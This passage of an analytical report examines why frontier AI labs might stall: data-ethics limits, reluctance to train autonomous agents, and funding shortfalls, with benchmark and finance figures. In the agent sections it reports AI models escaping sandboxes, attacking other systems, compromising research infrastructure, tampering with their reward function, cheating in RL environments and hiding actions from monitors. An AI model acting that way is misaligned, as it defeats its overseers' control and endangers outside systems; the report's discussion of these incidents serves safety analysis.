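Most of the controlled evidence comes from models far smaller than those at the frontier. Fan and colleagues caution that larger models memorise more and learn facts faster, so they may lose more when a lab withholds good sources. Their medical results are consistent with this: restoring the medical sites helped more in the 1.7-trillion-token run than in a 100-billion-token one. Across a broader set of factual questions, however, the gap narrowed with longer training. Fan and colleagues also could not properly test mathematics and science, which often require reasoning that models of this size can't do.

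Frontier developers also rely heavily on synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which need less of the text that publishers want to protect. For the Apertus 1.5 reinforcement learning runs, Xu and colleagues used about 349,000 problems, mostly in areas where software can check the answer, such as mathematics, programming and automatically generated puzzles. A lab can produce many such problems without copying anyone's articles. Experiments on web text alone may therefore overstate how much capability a lab loses by excluding text on ethical grounds.

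They could also understate it if a weak start limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Xu and colleagues compared two versions of their 8-billion-parameter model, one of which was also trained on worked examples of reasoning about images and audio. After both received the same text-only reinforcement learning, the more broadly trained version kept its lead in reasoning and extended it in mathematics. Missing web pages are a different disadvantage, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that later training will erase it.

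### The price of pirated books

Ignoring data ethics can be expensive too. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using pirated books to train Claude. The company settled for $1.5 billion in 2025, and a federal judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to Silicon Canals. The Associated Press's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls it the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement suit and adds that several parties have appealed.

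Anthropic's legal problem was how it had obtained the books. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that an earlier judge in the case, William Alsup, had held that AI companies could train on legally purchased books but not on pirated copies. His ruling remains in place after the settlement but doesn't bind other courts.

At an assumed $30 a copy, 482,000 books would have cost about $14.5 million, or 1% of the settlement. Anthropic downloaded millions of books, but even five million would have cost $150 million at that price. Scanning them would have added to the cost and taken time, which matters in a race. Still, Anthropic could have obtained much the same text for a fraction of the settlement amount.

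The settlement did not stall Anthropic, which led the Artificial Analysis index four months after the final approval. The payment might have put a poorer lab out of business. Buying a book does not give a lab the author's consent to train on it, so a lab that insists on consent would still need licences.

### Could data ethics cause a stall?

A lab that trained only on openly licensed text could plausibly stall, especially if it also refused to buy licences or to train on synthetic text. It would have perhaps 2 trillion tokens, while Alibaba used 36 trillion for a small model. Anthropic plainly did not follow so strict a rule. Honouring opt-outs or removing pathogen biology seems very unlikely to cause a stall by itself, though opt-outs could slow progress more if many more sites block crawlers. A lab that blames its stall on data ethics should therefore say exactly what it refused to use,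 because the explanation is hard to believe if it only honoured robots.txt.

A conclusive experiment would train several frontier-scale models with the same computing power and methods, one on unrestricted data and each of the others under a single restriction. All would then undergo the same reinforcement learning and take the same tests. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, a one-point loss would put a lab less than a month behind, and a ten-point loss would put it almost nine months behind. No developer is likely to pay for so many frontier runs to answer this question alone.

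A smaller version of the experiment is possible for opt-outs because the Apertus team publishes its code, data recipes and intermediate models. Researchers could take the 70B model just before the last main stage of its continued pretraining, which used 403 billion tokens, and run that stage twice, with and without the excluded pages. Together, the two runs would use about 5% as many tokens as the original 15 trillion. Both models would then need the same reinforcement learning. Adding the pages so late gives only an approximate answer, but Fan and colleagues did the same with their small models, so the results would be roughly comparable. If the gap were no larger at 70 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, opt-outs would be a poor explanation for any lab's stall. If it grew sharply with size, compliance might be reducing frontier models' capabilities much more than the small models suggest.

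## Reluctance to train autonomous agents

A lab with all the data it wants can still fall behind if it declines to build a certain kind of system. In 2026 that system is most likely to be an autonomous agent, because the leading labs use agents in their own research and several prominent researchers think nobody should build highly autonomous ones yet. A lab that agreed would fall behind mainly on long tasks, and how far would depend on how fast other labs' agents were improving at them.

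### Why long tasks are hard

If an agent gets each step right with probability *r* and any mistake ruins the job, it finishes a job of *n* steps with probability *r*^*n*. This formula gave the earlier figures for 100 steps of 37% at 99% reliability and 90% at 99.9%. At 99% per step, the agent has a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps and an 80% chance of finishing 22. At 99.9%, it has the same chances of finishing about 693 and 223 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps the agent can finish at a given chance of success.

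METR measures length in human time. It has skilled people and models attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
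|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10% |

If models made errors at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, as in the step example. The measured ratios are much lower, so success must depend on more than a task's length. The models fail some fairly short tasks and complete some very long ones. A customer who can't check an agent's work should care more about the 80% horizon. It rose by about 40% between the two Claude models while the 50% horizon more than doubled, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure that the two grew at different rates.

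Reinforcement learning raises time horizons by training a model on whole jobs, such as repairing a faulty program, with software checking the result. Training reinforces whatever the model did in its successful attempts. That can include testing its own work or trying another approach when the first one fails, so the model can learn to recover from mistakes as well as make fewer of them. The method is inefficient on long tasks, because hours of work may yield a single score. It is also hard to apply where nobody can confirm success quickly, such as choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

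### Why METR's figures are uncertain

When METR (2026) revised its test suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. The new tasks and software raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate is 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

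A longer time horizon is also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of these evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reports.

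Real work may also be harder than the tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with automatic marking favour tidy problems. He finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once on more than half of the 4–8 hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully. A lab without agents would therefore give up less useful work than METR's chart suggests.

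### The case against building agents

The training that makes an agent persistent can also make it dangerous. OpenAI found that one of its long-running models kept looking for ways out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) when earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

Anthropic researchers tested how this can happen by deliberately training a model on 80 flawed RL environments, in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building biological weapons if that satisfied a grader. Neither the model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly.

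Supporters of abstention can take this as evidence that rewarding a system for results is risky in itself. Anthropic draws the narrower conclusion that developers need to find and repair the flawed environments, but it has found this difficult. In February 2026 it discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of cheating. During its freeze in April it flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use, and its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

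Yoshua Bengio would stop rewarding AI systems for results altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. To reduce the risk that it develops aims of its own, they would train it towards a fixed objective that doesn't depend on interacting with the world, or ask it only about hypothetical situations. It would also help people build smarter AI, a task that Bengio and his colleagues consider especially dangerous to give to agents.

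Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face took a more moderate position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argued that the risks to people grow as users give agents more control, and they objected most to systems that can write and run their own code without preset limits. They accepted less autonomous agents that leave a person in control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation, the bounded design that Singh describes, is also a compromise.

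These positions would cost a lab very different amounts in lost sales. A lab that followed Mitchell could still sell a coding agent that asks permission before doing anything drastic, and would lose only the work that nobody wants to supervise. A lab that built only a Scientist AI would have no agent to sell.

### LawZero's progress

Bengio founded LawZero to build the Scientist AI. In July 2026 his team published a mathematical safety case for it, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises. The predictor learns to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. Its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers, so it has no incentive to give a false answer to influence events. To cause serious harm, it would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate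 answers, and the team argues that under stated conditions training is extremely unlikely to produce this.

The argument holds only if its conditions do, and it doesn't show that the system would predict well. Somebody could also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. LawZero plans to use separate, auditable code for any searches or tools, with a guardrail that withholds answers it rates as too risky. The whole system's safety would then depend on the guardrail as well as the mathematics.

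LawZero started in June 2025 with $30 million, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, or $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for more researchers, a Berlin office and its own computing infrastructure in Canada. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million. The new funding is less than a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes that LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to protect itself from market and government pressure, though two governments now provide most of its known funding.

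LawZero has to keep up with frontier capabilities because it also wants its system to monitor other developers' agents. According to TRT World, Bengio told The Guardian that such a monitor must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. If LawZero stalled below that level, the stall would directly reduce risk very little, since a predictor without goals adds little hazard, and other labs would lose a monitor they might have used. A stall at a lab that abstains from training agents is therefore more likely to raise total risk than to lower it, provided that the lab's approach would have worked and that others would have adopted it.

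### Why agents may beat tools

The writer Gwern Branwen gave the best-known argument against this approach in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only gives advice or predictions, so a person has to decide what to do with each answer. That takes time and money, and companies that let the AI act will tend to beat those that don't. Gwern also thought agents would become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to examine, which experiments to run and what to compute next should learn faster than one that passively receives its training material.

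His commercial argument looks strong in 2026. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices the company charges outside developers, which comes to more than $150,000 over 250 working days. Its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, so these figures are better evidence of heavy use than of value. But customers who can delegate hours of programming are unlikely to settle for a tool that only offers suggestions.

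Gwern's claim about intelligence is harder to test, but METR's study of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much AI helps research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that using AI produced about 80% of the company's recent acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would have advanced at about 1.2 times its old pace, a little over 60% of its actual speed. A lab without such help would therefore lose about four and a half months a year to a rival that had it.

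This probably overstates how much a lab loses by refusing to train agents. METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant rather than for fully autonomous work. The lab could also buy agents for its researchers, if its rivals would sell them. It would then avoid creating a dangerous agent itself but help fund the development of others, which someone who objects to agents on principle might find hard to defend.

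### The pauses of 2026

Three pauses in 2026 give some idea of what happens when a frontier lab temporarily stops training agents. After its July disclosures, Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments on its unreleased models for several weeks. Most of its RL had resumed by 31 August, although some of those environments still needed manual review or an improved monitor. Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index in November, so the pause does not seem to have done lasting damage.

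OpenAI's first pause was more disruptive. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also stopped RL on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring system is a permanent expense and, by OpenAI's estimate, adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

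On 7 August OpenAI further restricted work on its Astra models because of their hacking ability. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the RL work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. By these figures, Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips, and total use fell by only about 2%. Pausing one model therefore slows a lab less than it might seem to, because researchers use the chips for other work.

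OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The model's training run was OpenAI's largest so far and used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Artificial Analysis, quoted in Willison (2026), placed Astra five points below Claude Fable 5.1. This gap is weak evidence that the pause set OpenAI back, because Astra set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index that month and Anthropic had been pausing too. OpenAI had restarted its largest RL run only six days before the launch, so any delay from that hold probably affected later models.

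In September OpenAI suspended training and tool use for its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. RL training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks later.

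The suspension brought some safety benefits. OpenAI told teams of agents to test its defences, and some escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. The company says it then fixed the flaws this exposed, and it barred internet access before training resumed. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the problems affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

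These pauses are a poor test of abstention because OpenAI and Anthropic paused at about the same time in the summer and both soon resumed training agents. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a pause should last as long as a lab needs to meet a reasonable safety standard. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) casts doubt on whether market pressure will allow the labs enough time.

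### The cost of delay

Suppose two labs have equal horizons, and one stops improving for a time *T* while the other's horizon keeps doubling every *D*. The second lab's horizon will then be 2^(*T*/*D*) times as long as the first's. METR's January revision put *D* at about four months for models released since 2023. The last column below uses eight months instead, in case performance on real work improves more slowly than test scores.

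| Length of pause | Rival's lead if horizons double every 4 months | Rival's lead if horizons double every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 6% | 3% |
| 2 weeks | 8% | 4% |
| 1 month | 19% | 9% |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |

METR cannot detect an 8% lead because its margins of error are too wide. A 2.8-fold lead could decide which product a customer buys, although Fithian's result means the lead's practical value depends on where the horizons start.

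The calculation assumes that the paused lab makes no progress, that its rivals do not slow down, and that the lab later resumes at its old pace. OpenAI's chip figures suggest that the first assumption is too pessimistic. If a lab makes half its normal progress during a two-week pause, it loses one week and its rival gains only 4%. The lab might also catch up by copying what its rivals did in the meantime. But if it needs its best agents to build their successors, falling behind could slow its later research and widen the gap.

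Abstaining from agent training differs from pausing it because the gap with rivals keeps growing. Suppose a lab declines to train on long tasks, and its models' time horizon (the length of tasks they can complete) doubles every eight months as a side effect of other improvements, while its rivals' horizons double every four. If they start level, the rivals' horizons will be 2.8 times as long as the lab's after one year and 8 times as long after two. A lab can take several short pauses and remain near the frontier, but it probably can't refuse this kind of training for years and still compete on agentic tasks.

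### Has abstention caused a lag?

No frontier lab is known to have fallen behind because it refused to train agents. LawZero and Conjecture are far from the frontier, but they never tried to compete there and have had much less money than the leading developers, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from their views on agents. Safe Superintelligence has no public product to measure.

If a stalled lab blamed its reluctance to train agents, outsiders could test that explanation by looking at where its models were weak. Not training agents should at first hurt its models much more on day-long programming jobs than on exam questions or short mathematics problems, which a model can answer without acting. A lab that trailed equally on all these tasks from the start would probably have some other problem. The test would become less reliable after a year or two, because rivals whose agents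 sped up their research would pull ahead on short questions as well.

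## Funding shortfalls

A lab with good data and capable agents can still stall if it can't pay for computing power. Its funding depends on customers and investors, who may change their minds faster than the lab can adjust its plans.

### What frontier development costs

The best public figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before it listed its shares. In the first half of the year, the company took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A year earlier, it had spent $2.33 billion against revenue of $1.16 billion, so this spending fell relative to revenue, from twice as much to a little over half.

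The computing bill covers running Claude for customers as well as training new models. Anthropic also spent $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and fees to partners, mainly the cloud companies that resell Claude. Its operating loss of $693 million implies total operating costs of about $17 billion. If the categories don't overlap, roughly $4.8 billion went to staff and everything else, a little over half of the computing bill.

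The $80.7 billion net loss in the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, is misleading. Of that, $72.4 billion is an accounting charge, recorded because Anthropic's convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) became worth more as the company's value rose. The company made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. By those figures, it reached the frontier on about $10 billion of investors' money, and customers paid for the rest.

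Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it has spent in the past. Its deals for computing and infrastructure since the end of 2025 add up to $417 billion, and some run for as long as 20 years. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion of its commitments whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about twice the cash and short-term investments it held in June. Estimates of the total differ. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts it at $441 billion, while Zvi puts the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

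OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, so outsiders have no comparable accounts for it, but it is raising money on a similar scale. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Richer companies also need outside money. In the week of Anthropic's filing, Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion, and SpaceX signed a lease worth about $40 billion for chips and servers.

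### Customers and investors

A lab that sells products can still run short of money, because it has to order computing power years before it knows how much customers will want. Early in 2026 Amodei said that if Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold in a year when it had planned for tenfold growth, "then you go bankrupt".

Suppose a lab earns $1 billion a year and expects revenue to grow tenfold in each of the next two years, to $100 billion. It signs contracts that will cost $60 billion in the second year. If revenue grows only fivefold each year, it reaches $25 billion, and the lab is at least $35 billion short even though its revenue has grown 25-fold. A lab in this position could fail after a capability stall of a few months.

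Anthropic had a mild version of this problem in the summer of 2026, when its quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 140% to about 45%. Zvi attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Complaints about data retention and an ordinary summer lull may also have contributed. The company was in no immediate danger, since revenue still rose to $16.8 billion for the quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. But the episode suggests that customers notice a modest lag within months.

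A lab without products can't misjudge demand, but it also has no income, so it has to raise money from investors again before its cash runs out. Those investors can't use sales to judge whether the research is working, so they have to rely on the founders' reputation, whatever results the lab shows them, and the general mood about AI.

Investors became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Some cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion but lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, and had received $11 billion by 6 November. Its valuation was $1.25 trillion, down from the $1.5 trillion it first sought, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Companies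 that can still raise this much are hardly short of money, but the same caution could put a lab that has nothing to sell out of business.

### OpenAI's restructuring in 2019

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 to develop AI for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (quoted in Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). Within four years they had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money.

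OpenAI said it had decided to grow much faster than it first planned because the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power. It expected to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. It knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise this capital and still serve its mission, so it created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, alongside its nonprofit.

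OpenAI's investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their stake, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence*, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. A limit that high would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, which is presumably why investors accepted it.

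Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI a few months later. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called this petty cash compared with what the company would need, and he was right. OpenAI's March 2026 round alone raised $122 billion.

OpenAI's funding fell short in 2019 because its plans had grown. Donations might have supported a small research group for years, but they could hardly have paid for a programme that OpenAI expected to cost billions. The restructuring kept OpenAI near the frontier and tied it to investors, whose terms became stricter as the sums grew. According to *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, investors in two later rounds reportedly gained the right to reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not free itself from the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines.

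A lab that has to return to investors for ever larger sums will find it hard to keep a structure designed to protect its mission. OpenAI originally planned to become a nonprofit again once it had paid investors and employees what it owed them, according to *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a talk from STVP, Stanford's entrepreneurship programme. OpenAI eventually announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, but Sam Altman proposed abandoning the capped-profit arrangement. He wrote that it had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate.

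Anthropic has given up less control so far. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board, and the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters. Partners hold much of the non-voting stock and have no say in most decisions. Investors accept such terms from a company whose shares they badly want, but a stalled lab would find it much harder to insist on them.

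### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever's lab, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has gone furthest without a product. It raised its first $1 billion by September 2024, three months after its launch. In 2025 investors put in about $2 billion more at a valuation of $30 billion, six times the earlier valuation, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. The lab then had about 20 employees and had told investors it would sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. Sutskever told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the one OpenAI was on, but didn't say publicly what it was.

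Despite SSI's funding, its co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Gross, left on 29 June 2025 and joined Meta's new superintelligence unit. Sutskever replaced him as chief executive. In a message to staff and investors, reproduced in SSI's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever acknowledged rumours that other companies wanted to buy the lab and made clear that he meant to continue, writing, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do."

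A year later the lab wanted far more computing power. On 27 July 2026 it announced an investment from Nvidia and access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) calls the investment "substantial" without giving a figure, and says Nvidia invested after getting rare access to the lab's research. This is the best outside evidence that the research is promising, but it isn't strong, because Nvidia also gains a customer that had mainly used Google's chips. Globes thinks SSI will probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors.

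Published estimates of SSI's total funding run from about $2 billion to $8 billion. The lowest, in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, doesn't seem to include the new investment. Globes gives $7 billion, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives more than $7 billion, and The Economist gives $8 billion, which Singh repeats. The $8 billion figure matches the two earlier rounds plus a reported $5 billion from Nvidia, so it is probably the most complete, though neither company has confirmed Nvidia's share.

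Even $8 billion would have paid for only about 160 days of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026. SSI can last much longer because it has few staff and no customers to serve, but using ten times as much computing power would shorten that time. The table illustrates this with invented spending figures, assuming staff costs of $0.1 billion a year and initial computing costs of $0.4 billion.

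| Situation | Money available | Spending a year | Time until it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the expansion | $3 billion | $0.5 billion | 6 years |
| Ten times the computing, same price per unit | $8 billion | $4.1 billion | 2 years |
| Ten times the computing, half the price per unit | $8 billion | $2.1 billion | 3.8 years |

A lab in this position has more money than before but must show results sooner. According to Globes, some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever in August for progress towards a product.

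Gavin Baker of the Atreides fund had suggested on a podcast that SSI would launch its first model that month. Globes also reported claims that the lab had already secretly released a model, and that this model could keep learning from what it read by updating its own parameters. The AI consultant Uri Eliabayev warned that constant learning might change such a model's character in unexpected ways, so nobody could assume it would be safer.

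SSI had released no model, product or paper by 14 November, 29 months after its founding, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). There is therefore no performance to judge, and the claims about continual learning remain rumours. In August FutureSearch had put the chance of any public release or announcement in 2026 at 8%, and the chance of none by the end of 2028 at 42%. It still rated SSI the most credible challenger among the new labs. That rating rests mostly on Sutskever's record and on research that only insiders and a few investors have seen.

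### Money for labs far from the frontier

SSI is an extreme case, but investors have backed many labs without products. The Economist counted 29 neolabs, of which at most ten had released a commercial product, so at least 19 depended almost entirely on outside funding. Only slightly more than half of the 29 had published code, often just as research demonstrations.

The labs' combined $23 billion averages about $790 million each, enough for 16 days of Anthropic's computing. Investors spread the money unevenly. If the total includes SSI's $8 billion and the $2 billion raised by Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, the other 27 labs averaged about $480 million. That can fund years of good research but not a frontier training programme at 2026 prices.

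Investors were still interested in such labs in December, despite the cooler market. Discovery Loop, founded by former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean and several colleagues, raised $1.2 billion in its first round with a team of 43, according to UA.News' *Jeff Dean’s AI startup raises $1.2 billion*.

These sums show that a lab can raise money without being near the frontier, but they are weaker evidence that a stalled lab can. Investors in a new lab are betting on what its famous researchers might do, before there are any benchmark results to judge them by. A stalled lab has usually released models that its rivals have beaten, so it has to explain why its next one will be different. SSI avoids this problem by keeping its work secret, so any struggling lab without a product has a reason to do the same.

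### When a shortfall is fatal

A shortfall is most likely to end a lab that has committed to payments it can't reduce. If customers leave and investors won't cover the difference, such a lab may have only months to find a buyer. A lab with no products and few fixed costs can shrink instead, but it too will close if its backers lose faith before it has results. None of the labs discussed here has yet failed in either way.

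If investors still believe in a lab but its legal structure can't offer them an adequate return, the lab is more likely to change that structure, as OpenAI did. It may also face pressure to relax its safety rules. A lab whose backers are patient and whose research doesn't depend on having the most chips may only be delayed, though a long delay would become a stall.

The effect of a funding shortfall on global risk depends partly on who owns the chips the lab uses. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which build or sell competing models. If Anthropic failed, rivals might therefore take over nearly all of its computing power.

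The debt behind Anthropic's chips could have the opposite effect. Special-purpose companies borrow money to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees much of the debt. The first of these deals raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day of Anthropic's filing. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, lenders might charge every AI developer higher interest or stop financing chips, which would slow the whole field. SSI's failure would probably not have either effect on a large scale, because it has few chips by frontier standards and its backers mostly bought shares.

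## Whether a safety-focused lab's failure shows that caution cannot compete

If a safety-focused lab ran out of money or fell a year behind, many people would blame its caution. Even if they were right about that lab, they could still be wrong to conclude that careful labs in general can't compete. Investors, officials and rival developers would act on that conclusion whether or not the evidence supported it.

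### Why one failure proves little

Labs fall behind for many reasons unrelated to safety, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick. A lab can start too late, lose its best researchers or bet on a method that doesn't work. Someone who knows only that a lab was careful and failed will probably blame caution too much.

Comparing careful labs with ordinary ones that had similar money and staff can mislead, because caution can affect both. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount its shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). If caution reduces a lab's funding and the lack of funding then causes a stall, comparing that lab only with equally underfunded ones hides part of the harm caution did. Matching labs on staff may instead hide a benefit of caution, since Amodei says responsible practices attract good researchers. A fair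 comparison would match labs on what they had before they chose their rules, such as their founders' record and their first funding.

Failure is also weak evidence because it is common. Suppose a careful lab has a 60% chance of failing if caution is a minor handicap and a 90% chance if it is a crippling one. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely should put the chance of a crippling handicap at 60% after seeing one careful lab fail, and at 20% after seeing one succeed. The numbers are invented, but a success should change the observer's estimate more than a failure when most labs fail anyway.

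This assumes that the successful lab was still careful. If caution is crippling, a lab might raise its chance of success from 10% to 25% by quietly dropping its rules while keeping its reputation. One success should then lower the observer's estimate of the probability that caution is crippling only to 38%.

### Careful and ordinary labs in 2026

The table covers the main American labs that have tried to reach the frontier. It leaves out LawZero and Conjecture, which never tried.

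| Lab | Stated caution | Why the label is contestable | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | High: safety is a central purpose | It has loosened its safety policy, and its models broke into real companies | At or near the top |
| Safe Superintelligence | High: safety is part of its only planned product | Outsiders have no product to check | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Medium: safety is one aim among several | It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds | Near the top |
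| Google | Medium: an ordinary company with a safety framework | Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call to slow down | Near the top |
| Meta | Medium to low: not a safety-focused lab | It studies how people might misuse its models | About six months behind in August |
| xAI | Low | Its owner also backed Amodei's call | Behind, though level on one index in August |

The table has too few labs for any pattern among them to show that caution made a lab stall. Five of the labs have public models that can be measured, and only one of the five, Anthropic, has a reputation for caution. Anthropic leads, while two of the other four are near the top and two trail. If Anthropic had stalled as well, three of the five would be trailing, and a lab picked at random would have a 60% chance of being one of them. Even if Anthropic were the only one trailing, a lab picked at random would have a one-in-five chance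 of being the one that trailed.

The labels are also partly subjective, because a lab may guard carefully against catastrophe and neglect everyday harm, or the reverse. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, earns its low rating mainly for everyday harm. In late 2025 users found that its chatbot, Grok, would sexualise photographs of real women and children. Anirban (2026), in *Grok Is a Straight Shooter*, reports that the British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission all opened inquiries in January 2026. xAI's sister company X has since restricted image editing. These events don't show how xAI would handle a model that could take over computer networks.

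### xAI's lag

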